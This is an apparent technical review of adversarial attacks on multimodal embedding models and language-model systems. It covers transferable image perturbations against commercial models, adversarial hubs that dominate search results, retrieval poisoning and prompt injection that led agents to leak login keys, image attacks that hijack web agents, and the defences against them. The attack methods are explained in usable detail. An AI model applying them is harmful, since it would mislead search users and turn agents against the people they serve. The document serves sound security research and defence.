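O-Attack differs from earlier methods mainly in how it uses its surrogate encoders. It compares images at several of each encoder's later layers instead of only the last one, and it randomly disables parts of the encoders during the attack. It also penalises disagreement among the surrogates, so two similarities of 0.5 score better than a pair of 0.9 and 0.1. Like M-Attack, it works on random crops of the image, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact position or scale. These measures make it harder for the attack to rely on the quirks of one encoder.

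The results on six of the models suggest that this matters more than the number of surrogates. O-Attack succeeded 81% of the time with three surrogates and 60% to 75% of the time with one or two. An earlier method, FOA-Attack, succeeded 46% of the time with three. O-Attack took about four minutes per image on a gaming graphics card.

To judge success, Nie and colleagues had each commercial model describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The language model was instructed to ignore fine details and to give scores from 0.5 to 0.7 when the subject was the same but the perspective differed or details were missing. A success therefore means the commercial model mostly recognised the target's main subject in the altered image.

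Some answers also mixed the two images. Several models described a photo of a motorboat, altered to match sheep in a field, as sheep inside a truck or other vehicle. A few answers called an altered picture surreal or distorted. At the strictest thresholds, success fell close to zero for many models.

But chance agreement can't explain the main result. One ineffective attack in the same comparison scored below 1% on average, so unrelated descriptions rarely passed the threshold. The altered images also reduced six commercial models' average accuracy on a different task, answering questions about photos, from 61% to 16%, although this test measured only whether the answers were wrong, not whether they matched the target.

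The choice of reference text can change the numbers a great deal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, introduced MPCAttack and tested it on four commercial models with the same threshold of 0.5:

| Commercial model | ImageNet photos, compared with the model's own description | Flickr30K photos, compared with human captions |
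|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79% | 13% |
| Average | 63% | 19% |

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the human captions, which describe each photo from several perspectives that a model's answer may not cover. This is plausible, but the photos changed as well, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Newer models were not consistently safer. MPCAttack succeeded 8% of the time on Claude 3.5 in its developers' test and 77% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the later comparison. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 88% on GPT-5 to 44% on GPT-5.4. The two studies used different target images, but differences this large probably also reflect the models. Nie and colleagues rightly warn against applying results from one version of a model to another.

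More reasoning showed no sign of protecting the models either. With O-Attack, GPT-5.5 described the target in 64% of cases when it answered directly and in 70% with a high level of reasoning, a difference that may be due to chance. O-Attack also hid unsafe content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76% of unsafe images before they were altered and 9% afterwards, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the rate fell from 66% to 1%.

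Li and colleagues also tested whether X-Transfer's single perturbation could make these models misdescribe photos in any way. It succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-5 and 55% on GPT-4o. The 56% for Claude 3.5 is harder to interpret, because even a very weak attack scored 36% on that model, compared with 5% to 7% on the others. Claude 3.5's descriptions of an image may have varied more.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report the highest rates in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. They observe that encoders rely on different parts of the same image, so a surrogate may direct the perturbation to regions that have little effect on the target model. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of a photo, asks a language model about what remains, and uses the changes in its answers to estimate which regions matter. It then concentrates the perturbation in those regions, while still computing all gradients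 on surrogates.

Images that VISTA made by querying an open language model succeeded up to 93% of the time on commercial models it had never queried. When it queried the commercial model itself, the rate rose to as much as 97%. The tests covered GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results suggest that queries can still help when a model returns only text. But these rates are the best results, not averages, so they don't show that VISTA is generally stronger than O-Attack.

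### The price in visibility

The white-box attack on photos worked at a bound of 1/255, but transfer to commercial models needs a much larger one. On six of these models, O-Attack's average success rate was 81% at 16/255, 67% at 12/255 and 48% at 8/255. The best earlier method reached 34% at 8/255.

In the viewer tests described earlier, people looking for alterations noticed most photos perturbed at 8/255, so the images that fool commercial models most reliably may not be illusions in the strict sense of looking unchanged. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels as evidence that their changes are visually subtle, but that ratio allows a typical change of up to about 8/255 per colour value and doesn't establish what people notice.

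### Has the barrier between architectures fallen?

The attack only partly works without access to the encoder. The 0% and 1% in the original transfer table came from a simple attack on one surrogate. Huang and colleagues later reported that untargeted perturbations made on ResNet surrogates transfer poorly to ViT encoders, while those made on ViT surrogates can transfer to ResNets and similar designs.

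*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) gives figures for that easier direction. DRA, an existing attack, was built on a ViT version of CLIP and disrupted 81% to 84% of searches in a CLIP version with filters like a ResNet's. DRA alters the text as well as the image, and it only has to prevent a correct match. The result shows that an attack built on one design can disrupt the other, but not that an attacker can choose where the embedding ends up.

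The attacks on commercial models were targeted, but they don't settle whether targeted attacks transfer between architectures, because companies reveal little about their models' encoders. Many of these encoders may be ViTs, like O-Attack's surrogates. Resemblance to CLIP also still seems to matter. When Li and colleagues removed one type of surrogate at a time, removing CLIP weakened the attack most. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer encoder that also matches images with text, weakened it too.

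Nie and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for transfer between different models. They compared how encoders arrange the same 1,000 images at different layers. For one pair, a large CLIP encoder and the open language model InternVL 3.5, the arrangements were more similar at some late layers than at the final one. An attack that matches only the final embedding may therefore miss much of what the models share. This fits O-Attack's better results, but similar arrangements don't guarantee that the same perturbation will work on both models.

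It also remains unclear how well these newer attacks work for targets that exist only as text. O-Attack always uses a target picture. Its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81% to 64% without the captions, but it wasn't tested with captions and no picture. An attacker would need that version to make a commercial model respond to a remark like Magritte's, which no obvious photo depicts. There is even less evidence for sound, since Zhang and colleagues tested their transfer, query-based and hybrid attacks only on images.

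## What could go wrong in search engines and other systems that use these embeddings?

An attacker who can add one altered image to a search engine's collection may be able to make it the top result for most searches, whatever the topic. In a laboratory test with 25,000 captions as queries, such an image came first about 85% of the time. A known correction to the similarity scores stops this, but it has little effect on images aimed at a single topic. The risks to recommendation services, chatbots that look up images and agents that browse the web are less certain, because most experiments on those systems used other kinds of attack. Papers in this field cite cases in commercial products, but all of those cases involved text.

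### Natural hubs

Even without an attacker, some items in an embedding space come up in searches far too often. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call this hubness in *Hubs in Space*. They measure it by counting how many other points have a given point among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average count is k. If a few points have very high counts, many others must have low ones, and some may never appear in results.

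In one experiment with 10,000 random points and k set to 5, the skewness of the counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few values are far above the rest. Hubness also tended to increase with the number of dimensions across 50 real datasets.

Part of the reason is simple geometry. If μ is the average of all the points and V is their average squared distance from μ, the average squared distance from a point x to the others is

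‖x − μ‖² + V

A point near the average is therefore closer than most points to the rest of the dataset. This hardly matters in three dimensions, because most points have a few neighbours that are much closer. In hundreds of dimensions, distances between points are fairly similar, so being slightly closer can put a point on many other points' nearest-neighbour lists.

Multi-modal search has the same problem. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) examined four systems that search for videos with text. In each, a few videos came up extremely often, while others never came up at all. They note that researchers still disagree about what causes such hubs.

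### Turning an image into a hub

An adversarial hub is an image or sound that an attacker has altered to be close to many queries at once. Zhang, Suya and colleagues make one with the same step-by-step method as an ordinary illusion, but the target is the centre of many queries instead of a single sentence. They encode a sample of n queries, scale each embedding qᵢ to length 1, and average them:

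c = (1/n) Σ qᵢ

The attack then alters the image to raise its cosine similarity to c. This works because, for any image embedding e of length 1, the average similarity to the queries is

(1/n) Σ e · qᵢ = e · c = ‖c‖ cos(e, c)

Moving an image's embedding towards the centre, c, therefore raises its average similarity to all the queries. The highest possible average is ‖c‖, the length of the centre. In ImageBind, the centre of the text queries had an average similarity of 0.454 to them, and the altered image reached 0.392. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the altered image's similarity to the centre, about 0.86. Genuine images averaged 0.311 with their own captions, so the altered image was typically closer to a caption than the caption's own photo was.

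The attacker doesn't need to know the actual queries, because a small sample has nearly the same centre. If the true centre has a length of 0.454, the average of 100 random queries should have a similarity of about 0.98 to it, and the average of 10 should have about 0.85. This fits the experiments, in which success levelled off at around 100 queries.

Aiming at a real caption is much less effective than aiming at the average of the queries. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues replaced the average with the most central individual query, the hub ranked first for 12% of captions instead of 85%. A real caption has its own details, which averaging removes.

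### One image for most searches

A hub with a high average similarity to queries doesn't always rank first in a search, because it has to be closer to the query than every other image is. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested this with 5,000 photos from MS COCO and 25,000 captions, five for each photo. They made each hub from 100 random captions with a perturbation bound of 16/255, added it to the collection, and searched with every caption. The table shows averages over 100 hubs.

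| Encoder | Correct photo first, no hub | Correct photo first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48% | 11% | 85% | 99% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 49% | 11% | 84% | 99% |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet | 28% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| AudioCLIP | 19% | 9% | 62% | 88% |

An attacker can alter an image so that a search engine returns it for many unrelated queries. In a test on ImageBind, one such image, called an adversarial hub, ranked first for 21,136 captions. The unaltered image that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions, and a perfect search engine would rank each photo first for only five.

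The hub displaced the correct photo from first place but rarely pushed it far down. In ImageBind, the correct photo was among the top ten for 81% of captions without the hub and 80% with it. A person searching would therefore see one irrelevant image at the top, such as an advertisement, followed by the usual results. Ten hubs might fill the first ten places, but these experiments added only one at a time.

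With a bound of 8/255, the hub still ranked first for 63% of captions. Raising the bound from 16/255 to 64/255 increased success only from 85% to 92%. In the viewer tests described earlier, people looking for alterations often noticed changes of this size, so a suspicious moderator might also notice a hub.

### Sound search and image-to-image search

The attack also worked when people searched for sounds with text, but it was much less successful when they searched for photos with other photos.

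| Search | Items in collection | ImageBind: hub first | ImageBind: hub in top ten | AudioCLIP: hub first | AudioCLIP: hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to photo | 5,000 | 85% | 99% | 62% | 88% |
| Text to sound | 816 | 52% | 81% | 58% | 86% |
| Photo to photo | 200 | 6% | 88% | 13% | 67% |

The sound collection came from AudioCaps, and the bound was 0.05. Even without a hub, ImageBind ranked the correct sound first for only 11% of captions, and AudioCLIP for only 6%.

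Zhang, Suya and colleagues attribute this resistance to the modality gap, and the ImageBind averages make that plausible. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, so a hub's average similarity to a large set of images can be at most about √0.292, or 0.54. That is higher than the 0.454 for texts, but genuine matches between images are also much closer. For example, the real and generated tiger pictures in the CrossFire experiments have a similarity of 0.67. A hub at 0.54 would rank below such a match, whereas a hub at 0.392 ranks well above the typical 0.311 between a photo and its caption.

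The photo-to-photo test used one picture from each of 200 bird species as the collection and 5,724 other bird photos as queries. The hub often reached the top ten, but the collection was so small that a random item would be there for 5% of queries. In OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub came first for 4% of queries, less than twice as many as the strongest natural hub. A collection of millions of varied images could give quite different results.

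### Hubs for a single topic

An attacker selling cars may want an image to appear only in searches for cars. The method stays the same, except that the attacker averages only queries about that topic. Zhang, Suya and colleagues defined topics in two ways, by a shared word and by grouping the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar embeddings. The results for ImageBind were:

| Type of hub | First for target captions | Top ten for target captions | First for other captions | Top ten for other captions |
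|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word | 29% | 62% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Clusters of captions are easier targets than captions that share a word, because clustering groups captions whose embeddings are close to a common centre. Captions that share the word "car" may describe quite different scenes, so the average of their embeddings is a shorter vector and no image can be very close to all of them.

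Both kinds of hub are supposed to go unnoticed outside their topic, but the cluster hubs also came first for 8.6% of the captions outside their cluster. That is more than 2,000 captions, compared with 25 in an average cluster, and about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub attracted. The word hubs came first for only about 50 unrelated captions, so they could be mistaken for natural hubs.

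The attacker in this test knew all the target captions. A second, more realistic test used hubs made from other datasets' captions in searches of MS COCO. Cluster hubs made from MSR-VTT's video captions came first for 91% of the matching MS COCO captions, and those from AudioCaps came first for 97%. Universal hubs, which target every topic, transferred less well. Those made from MSR-VTT captions came first 36% of the time, and those from bird photo captions only 5%. An attacker who wants to appear in every search therefore needs a fairly good idea of what people search for, but one who targets a single topic needs only similar captions from elsewhere.

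### Hubs without access to the encoder

Zhang, Suya and colleagues also made hubs without using the target encoder's parameters, by treating one of the four encoders in the MS COCO test as unknown and building the hub on the other three. The hub ranked first for 77% of captions in ImageBind and 76% in OpenCLIP-ViT, but for at most 0.2% in AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-ResNet.

The successes are less impressive than they appear because ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT are closely related and each served as a surrogate for the other. Ordinary illusions usually transferred between AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-ResNet, so the failures are more surprising. The hubs may have failed because a hub has to outrank 5,000 photos for thousands of different queries, while the ordinary illusions only had to outrank a list of labels.

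Hubs made by random search without a surrogate, using up to 100,000 queries each, ranked first for 1% to 5% of captions and in the top ten for 15% to 23%. This is a poor universal attack by comparison, but it would still put an unwanted image on the first page of roughly one search in five.

The test closest to a commercial service used an image search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made their hubs using OpenCLIP-ViT and searched the same 200 bird photos. A hub came first for 7.5% of queries and was in the top five for 31.7%, compared with about 0.5% and 2.5% for an item chosen at random. The researchers describe the results as comparable to their simulated tests, but only the first-place rate is comparable. When they had full access to OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub reached the top five 61% of the time.

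The test shows that a hub can influence an application even when the attacker doesn't have its exact encoder. It is weak evidence of how Pinecone's customers would fare, because it used a demonstration program, a tiny collection and the most resistant kind of search.

### Correcting the scores

Search engines can reduce natural hubness by lowering the scores of items that are close to everything. The method that Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested is querybank normalisation, which Bogolin and colleagues developed for cross-modal search. It keeps a bank of N typical queries and compares every item in the collection with them in advance. If sⱼ is item j's similarity to a new query and pⱼᵢ is its similarity to the i-th query in the bank, the corrected score is

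exp(β sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(β pⱼᵢ)

The constant β controls the strength of the correction, and Bogolin and colleagues usually set it to 20. An item close to every query in the bank has a large denominator and therefore a low score.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 queries and a hub has a similarity of 0.39 to all of them and to the new query. Its corrected score is 1/1,000. A genuine photo might have a similarity of 0.31 to the new query and 0.014 to each query in the bank. Its corrected score is e^(20 × 0.296)/1,000, or about 0.37. The photo ranked below the hub before the correction, but its score is now over 300 times the hub's.

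A badly chosen bank can make search less accurate. On a text-to-video test, a bank of film descriptions lowered the share of correct first results from 14.9% to 11.6%. Bogolin and colleagues therefore apply the correction only if the top result for a new query was also the top result for at least one query in the bank. With this rule, the unsuitable bank no longer lowered accuracy, and a suitable bank of 5,000 captions raised it to 17.0%.

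The correction was very effective against universal hubs in ImageBind:

| Type of hub | First for target captions, no correction | First for target captions, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Shared word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |

It also brought the share of correct first results back up from 11% to 50%, but the universal hub still appeared in the top ten for 12% of captions.

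Topic hubs survive the correction because, much like genuine images, they are close to the queries on their topic and much less close to most others, which keeps the denominator small. For example, a hub with a similarity of 0.5 to its target queries and 0.1 to the typical query in the bank would score about 3, well above the genuine photo's 0.37. The correction also made the cluster hubs harder to notice, reducing the share of unrelated captions for which they ranked first from 8.6% to 0.1%.

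### Is the correction too expensive?

Zhang, Suya and colleagues consider querybank normalisation impractical for large, changing collections because it requires too much computation. They argue that the bank might need millions or billions of queries, and that the search engine would have to repeat its calculations for the whole collection after every addition. If it updated less often, a new hub could dominate results until the next update. A variant that is over 100 times faster still left a universal hub in the top ten for 45% of captions.

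The second part of this argument is probably too pessimistic. A new image doesn't change the similarities between the existing images and the bank, so the search engine only has to compare the new image with the bank and check whether it beats the current top results. Pathak and Sharma (2026) used similar bookkeeping in *When Global Gating Is Enough* to screen text documents before adding them to a database. Checking each document against 5,571 test queries and updating the records took about 0.9 milliseconds, or 3% of the total time to add it.

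The size of the query bank is a more serious concern. Bogolin and colleagues found that a few thousand queries are enough to improve ordinary search. That many may also expose a hub that is close to everything, but covering every topic an attacker might choose could take far more, and even then the correction might not detect a hub aimed at a single topic.

### Counting how often an item appears

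A search engine could instead look for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) presents a tool from Cisco that runs thousands of sample queries and flags items that come up unusually often. In collections of about 5,000 images with ten planted hubs, the tool ranked nine of the hubs among the ten most suspicious items and all ten among the top 20.

Topic hubs were harder to find. In a test with 15 harmless universal hubs and ten malicious topic hubs, the harmless ones filled the whole inspection list. When the tool used only queries on the right topic, it found every malicious hub. A search engine's operators would have to run such a check for each topic they wanted to protect.

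Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from separate checks by topic. In most of their tests, a text that was close to many queries on one topic was also close to many queries on other topics, so a single overall check caught it. They found an exception in a small, isolated medical topic, where a successful hub evaded both kinds of check. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because an overall check with a fixed threshold can flag any number of items.

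Their experiments show what it costs an attacker to hide. They penalised each topic hub for appearing in searches on other topics, and increased the penalty step by step:

| Penalty | In top ten for its own topic | In top ten across all topics | Caught by the overall check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 21% | 100% |
| Low | 59% | 7% | 100% |
| Medium | 25% | 1% | 93% |
| High | 7% | 0% | 36% |

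An adversarial hub lost most of its value before it could usually evade the check. But the check also flagged 86% of natural hubs, which are legitimate documents. The count alone can't separate adversarial hubs from natural ones, so somebody would have to judge flagged items by other means, such as their source.

Neither detector has been tested on altered images. Pathak and Sharma worked only with text, and Habler and colleagues optimised their planted hubs directly as embeddings rather than producing image files. Habler and colleagues also list attackers who know about the detector as an open problem. Still, the results suggest that counting could complement querybank normalisation. A cluster hub that comes first for 2,000 unrelated captions should stand out in a count of uncorrected results, even though normalisation barely affects it. A word hub that comes first for about 50 would be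 much harder to distinguish from a natural hub.

### Recommendations

Many recommendation services suggest items whose embeddings are close to those of something a user has already watched, heard or bought. In principle, a hub could appear in a large share of those suggestions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues say people have financial or political motives to try this in music streaming, online shopping and social media.

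The search experiments did not include a recommendation service, so the risk to such services is an inference. These services often compare items of the same kind, such as one song with another. If they behave like image-to-image search, universal hubs would be less effective against them than against text search. Many also use purchase histories, ratings or popularity, which an altered image can't directly change. But a seller might gain from even a few extra recommendations, so the attack could still be worthwhile with a low success rate.

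### Chatbots that look things up

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for material related to a user's question and passes it to a language model, which uses it to write the answer. To influence the answer, an attacker must get an item retrieved and then get the model to use its claims or follow its instructions. An adversarial hub could help with the first step, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues leave its use in such systems to future work.

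Research on text shows how much these attacks depend on getting the planted item retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted documents containing malicious instructions in 11 standard collections. Without further changes, the documents were never retrieved for natural questions. When the researchers added a short string of words optimised for one question, retrieval was close to 100% across eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per question.

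Chang and colleagues also tested the second step. A user asked a system of several GPT-4o agents only for a summary of emails on a common topic, but one poisoned email led the agents to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials. An altered image might be retrieved similarly without the odd string of words, but this experiment doesn't show that the image could also deliver instructions.

Images can mislead a model once it has retrieved them. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited photos to support wrong answers, for example to a question about how many toes a rooster has. They added one edited photo per question to collections of up to 30,000 images. Across six recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system retrieved the photo and gave the attacker's answer in 40% to 65% of cases. These rates cover only photos that had passed a check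 on whether the edit supported the wrong answer, and about 73% passed on the first attempt.

Even on questions that the models could answer correctly without an image, the edited photo led them to the wrong answer more than 60% of the time on average.

A person who looked closely at these edits would see the same false detail as the model, so they are not adversarial illusions. They also didn't need to distort the embedding, because the rest of the photo was still relevant to the question, so even an encoder that resisted illusions perfectly would be vulnerable to this attack. In the MS COCO collection of 30,000 images, an older CLIP encoder ranked the edited photo first for 67% of questions, compared with 84% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer encoder. Better search may have made the attack easier, because the edited photo was one of the most relevant images.

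### Agents that read web pages

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as buying a product online, by reading pages and choosing what to click. A seller who controls only one product photo could try to influence the agent's decisions. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 such tasks in a simulated web environment with shopping, classified advertisements and a forum. They altered one image by up to 16/256, which left about 95% of the page's pixels unchanged, and counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

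| Agent | What the attacker used | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with captions from an open model | The open model's parameters | 67% |
| GPT-4o with captions from an open model | The open model's parameters | 31% |
| GPT-4o with captions it wrote itself | Four CLIP encoders | 19% |
| GPT-4o with no captions | Four CLIP encoders | 10% |

The headline figure of 67% comes from an attack on a program that writes captions for the agent, so it is not evidence about shared embeddings. The attacks in the last two rows closely resemble adversarial illusions, because they moved the photo towards a chosen text in the embedding spaces of several CLIP encoders. Their success rates were lower partly because of the setting. In a separate test, the attack worked better when the altered image filled more of the screenshot and when no text on the page described the original image. Success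 ranged from 13% for a small image with accurate text nearby to 55% for a large image without such text.

In 38% of cases, GPT-4o's own caption for the altered photo supported the attacker's goal, but the agent achieved that goal only half as often, so a wrong caption doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Adding a second model to check the agent's work reduced the attacker's success from 31% to 25% when only the main agent received the misleading caption. When the checker received it too, success rose to 36%.

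Later papers report much higher success rates. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes an attack that made agents choose the attacker's intended action in 85% to 96% of cases across four set-ups. In the same comparison, the strongest earlier method reached at most 18%, and Wu and colleagues' attack was unreliable. These figures are for page layouts that the attacker had used while preparing the image. A real attacker often can't know exactly how the page will look, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

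*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) studied a simpler decision, in which a model chooses the most desirable of several images. It reports a 100% attack success rate on three open models (LLaVA-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.1). The attack uses CLIP embeddings to guide an image generator, which redraws the picture to look more appealing to the model. It doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so the result isn't an illusion in the strict sense.

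The procedure behind the 100% success rate stops once the model picks the new image at least as often as it would by chance, which is a quarter of the time with four options. The model may therefore not always have chosen the image in a successful case, but a seller whose product photo was rarely picked at first could still benefit.

Attackers can also alter images and sounds to make chatbots break their developers' safety rules. Jain and colleagues identify this as a goal of 21 of the 65 works they compare.

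### Commercial services and real incidents

The experiments on illusions and hubs directly tested two commercial products, Amazon's Titan encoder and Pinecone's tutorial application. Zhang, Suya and colleagues cite Wayfair, a furniture retailer that uses embeddings from Google's Vertex AI, as an example of a company that uses such encoders in its products, but they did not attack that service.

Neither result is strong evidence about the multi-modal encoders that companies sell in late 2026. Providers can replace or retrain an encoder without changing the name of the service, which could change the results. Chang and colleagues succeeded more recently against OpenAI's embedding models, but those models handle only text. The experiments described earlier that attacked newer commercial language models didn't measure effects on search. A test of a current service would have to add a hub to a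 large, varied collection and search it with real queries.

Some papers describe attacks on deployed products as real-world incidents, but these are distinct from the laboratory work on images. The two that Habler and colleagues cite were demonstrations by security researchers. In one, Zenity showed that a single document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, confidently give false answers. In the other, Noma Security used a shared Google document with hidden instructions to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and files. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

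In all three cases, a language model retrieved text and then trusted it. The cases show that attackers could exploit this route in widely used products, and they might also be able to do so with an altered image that ranks highly in searches. The cases are not evidence that anyone has used an adversarial illusion or an adversarial hub against a live service.

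## Do compression, consistency checks and purification stop illusions?

Saving an image as a JPEG before encoding it stops most ordinary illusions, as do several other simple changes to the input. But an attacker who expects the compression can make illusions that survive it, and these succeeded about 90% of the time. Newer defences, which rebuild the image with a generative model, also stop ordinary illusions, and the best of them preserve more of the image's actual content. Their developers have tested some of them against attacks designed with the defence in mind, but those tests were too limited to show how well the defences resist such attacks.

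These defences all exploit the same weakness in the usual attack, which searches for one exact set of pixel values. A change that hardly affects how an encoder embeds a genuine photo can therefore ruin an illusion. The defences work on the input, so the encoder doesn't need retraining. Unlike querybank normalisation, they also don't need a collection of typical queries.

### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people rarely notice. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually in larger steps for finer patterns. If the step is 20, JPEG stores a strength of 44 as 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 48 disappears, because JPEG still stores 40.

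Zhang and colleagues tested this with illusions made in 200 steps at a bound of 16/255. They made a second set with an approximation of JPEG built into the attack, to favour changes that survive compression.

| Image given to the encoder | ImageBind: target label first | ImageBind: alignment | AudioCLIP: target label first | AudioCLIP: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary illusion | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
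| Ordinary illusion after JPEG | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
| Compression-resistant illusion | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| Compression-resistant illusion after JPEG | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

Compression worked less well for AudioCLIP, where 27% of the ordinary illusions still succeeded. The illusions' average alignment with their target labels was 0.07, no higher than that of unaltered photos with random labels, which matched 1% of the time. What remained of the perturbation may have pushed the images away from the other labels, so the target ranked first despite its low score.

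In ImageBind, the resistant illusions worked better after compression than before (88% against 72%). Rounding can explain this. JPEG rounds a pattern strength of 44 to 40 and one of 52 to 60, so a perturbation that raises the strength by 8, from 44 to 52, raises the stored value by 20. An attack that takes compression into account can benefit from such jumps.

Making the illusions resist compression cut their alignment in ImageBind by about half. The remaining alignment is still enough to fool a classifier, but image generators need a closer match, as the query-based illusions showed. Compression may therefore protect a generator better than a classifier, even against an attacker who expects it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and a longer search might achieve higher alignment.

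### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

A defence that stops every existing attack can still fail against one designed to get past it. Security researchers therefore test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. For most products, it is reasonable to assume attackers have this knowledge, because developers publish many defences and attackers can guess others.

Such a test can also mislead if the attack is badly suited to the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that obfuscated gradients can give a false sense of security. In JPEG compression, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the stored image because of rounding. The gradient is then zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. Images that fool the system still exist, and Zhang and colleagues found them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding. An attack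 that fails because it can't use the gradient is therefore little evidence that the defence is secure.

### Comparing an image with altered copies

A consistency check makes slightly altered copies of an image, such as blurred or mirrored versions, and compares their embeddings with the original's. A genuine photo of a dog should have a similar embedding when mirrored. An illusion usually loses its match with the target when altered, so the copies' embeddings end up far from the original's. The defender can run the check without knowing what the image really shows or which target the attacker chose.

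Zhang and colleagues measured these similarities for 100 ImageNet photos. The results for ImageBind were:

| Alteration | Unaltered photos | Ordinary illusions | Compression-resistant illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Random affine change (such as a shift or rotation) | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Colour change | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Mirror image | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
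| Change of perspective | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Ordinary illusions are easy to recognise because they score 0.37 on average, compared with 0.88 for unaltered photos. The compression-resistant ones average 0.78, and their scores overlap with those of unaltered photos, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these illusions defeat this defence too.

The scores overlap, but by less than the averages suggest. For the JPEG copies, the standard deviation was 0.04 for unaltered photos and 0.08 for resistant illusions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 0.83 would catch about 89% of the resistant illusions and wrongly flag about 11% of unaltered photos. If one image in a thousand were an illusion, the check would flag more than a hundred unaltered photos for every illusion it caught, which would be too many false alarms for most services.

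The mirror test would work much better for AudioCLIP, where unaltered photos scored 0.97 and resistant illusions 0.71, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.07. A cut-off of 0.91 would separate nearly all of them. However, these illusions were designed to survive compression, not mirroring. An attacker who knew about the test could include mirroring in the search in the same way, so this advantage would probably not last.

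### Rebuilding the image and taking a vote

Purification replaces the image with a new version produced by a generative model. The model has learned to reproduce ordinary images, so it should keep the visible content and remove the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues doubted Defense-GAN, an early method of this kind, because its developers had evaluated it only on small pictures of handwritten digits.

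Akbarian and colleagues tested purification directly on adversarial illusions. Their main method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and then decodes it back into an image. The code includes some randomness, so each pass produces a slightly different image. The defence makes ten versions, runs the application on each, and chooses the most common result.

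The evaluation used the illusions the original team released for ImageBind. BindDiffusion generated an image from each embedding, and a separate classifier labelled the image.

| Treatment of the input | Clean photo: picture has true label | Illusion: picture has true label | Illusion: picture has target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Blur | 29% | 26% | 0% |
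| Mirror image | 45% | 17% | 0% |
| Random affine change | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| One pass through the VAE | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| One pass through a diffusion model | 39% | 25% | 0% |
| Ten VAE versions and a vote | 46% | 43% | 0% |
| Ten diffusion versions and a vote | 45% | 34% | 0% |

The defence cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 0%, but so did JPEG compression and even mirroring the image. Akbarian and colleagues' supplement also reports an average similarity of 0.15 between an illusion and its treated version for both the VAE and JPEG, so the two methods disrupt these illusions about equally.

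The VAE is better at recovering the true content. With ten versions and a vote, 43% of the generated pictures had the true label, compared with 42% for clean photos without any defence. This comparison somewhat overstates the defence's success, because the vote also raised the figure for clean photos to 46%, but the treated illusions still worked almost like ordinary photos.

Most of this gain comes from the vote. A single pass through the VAE recovered the true label for only 22% of illusions, fewer than JPEG's 25%. Akbarian and colleagues did not apply voting to the simple treatments. A random affine change would be a good candidate for voting, because it recovered 32% in one attempt and each attempt is different. If the test used about 100 images, as the original experiment did, the gap between 32% and 43% could be due to chance, but the rise from 22% to 43% is too large to explain that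 way.

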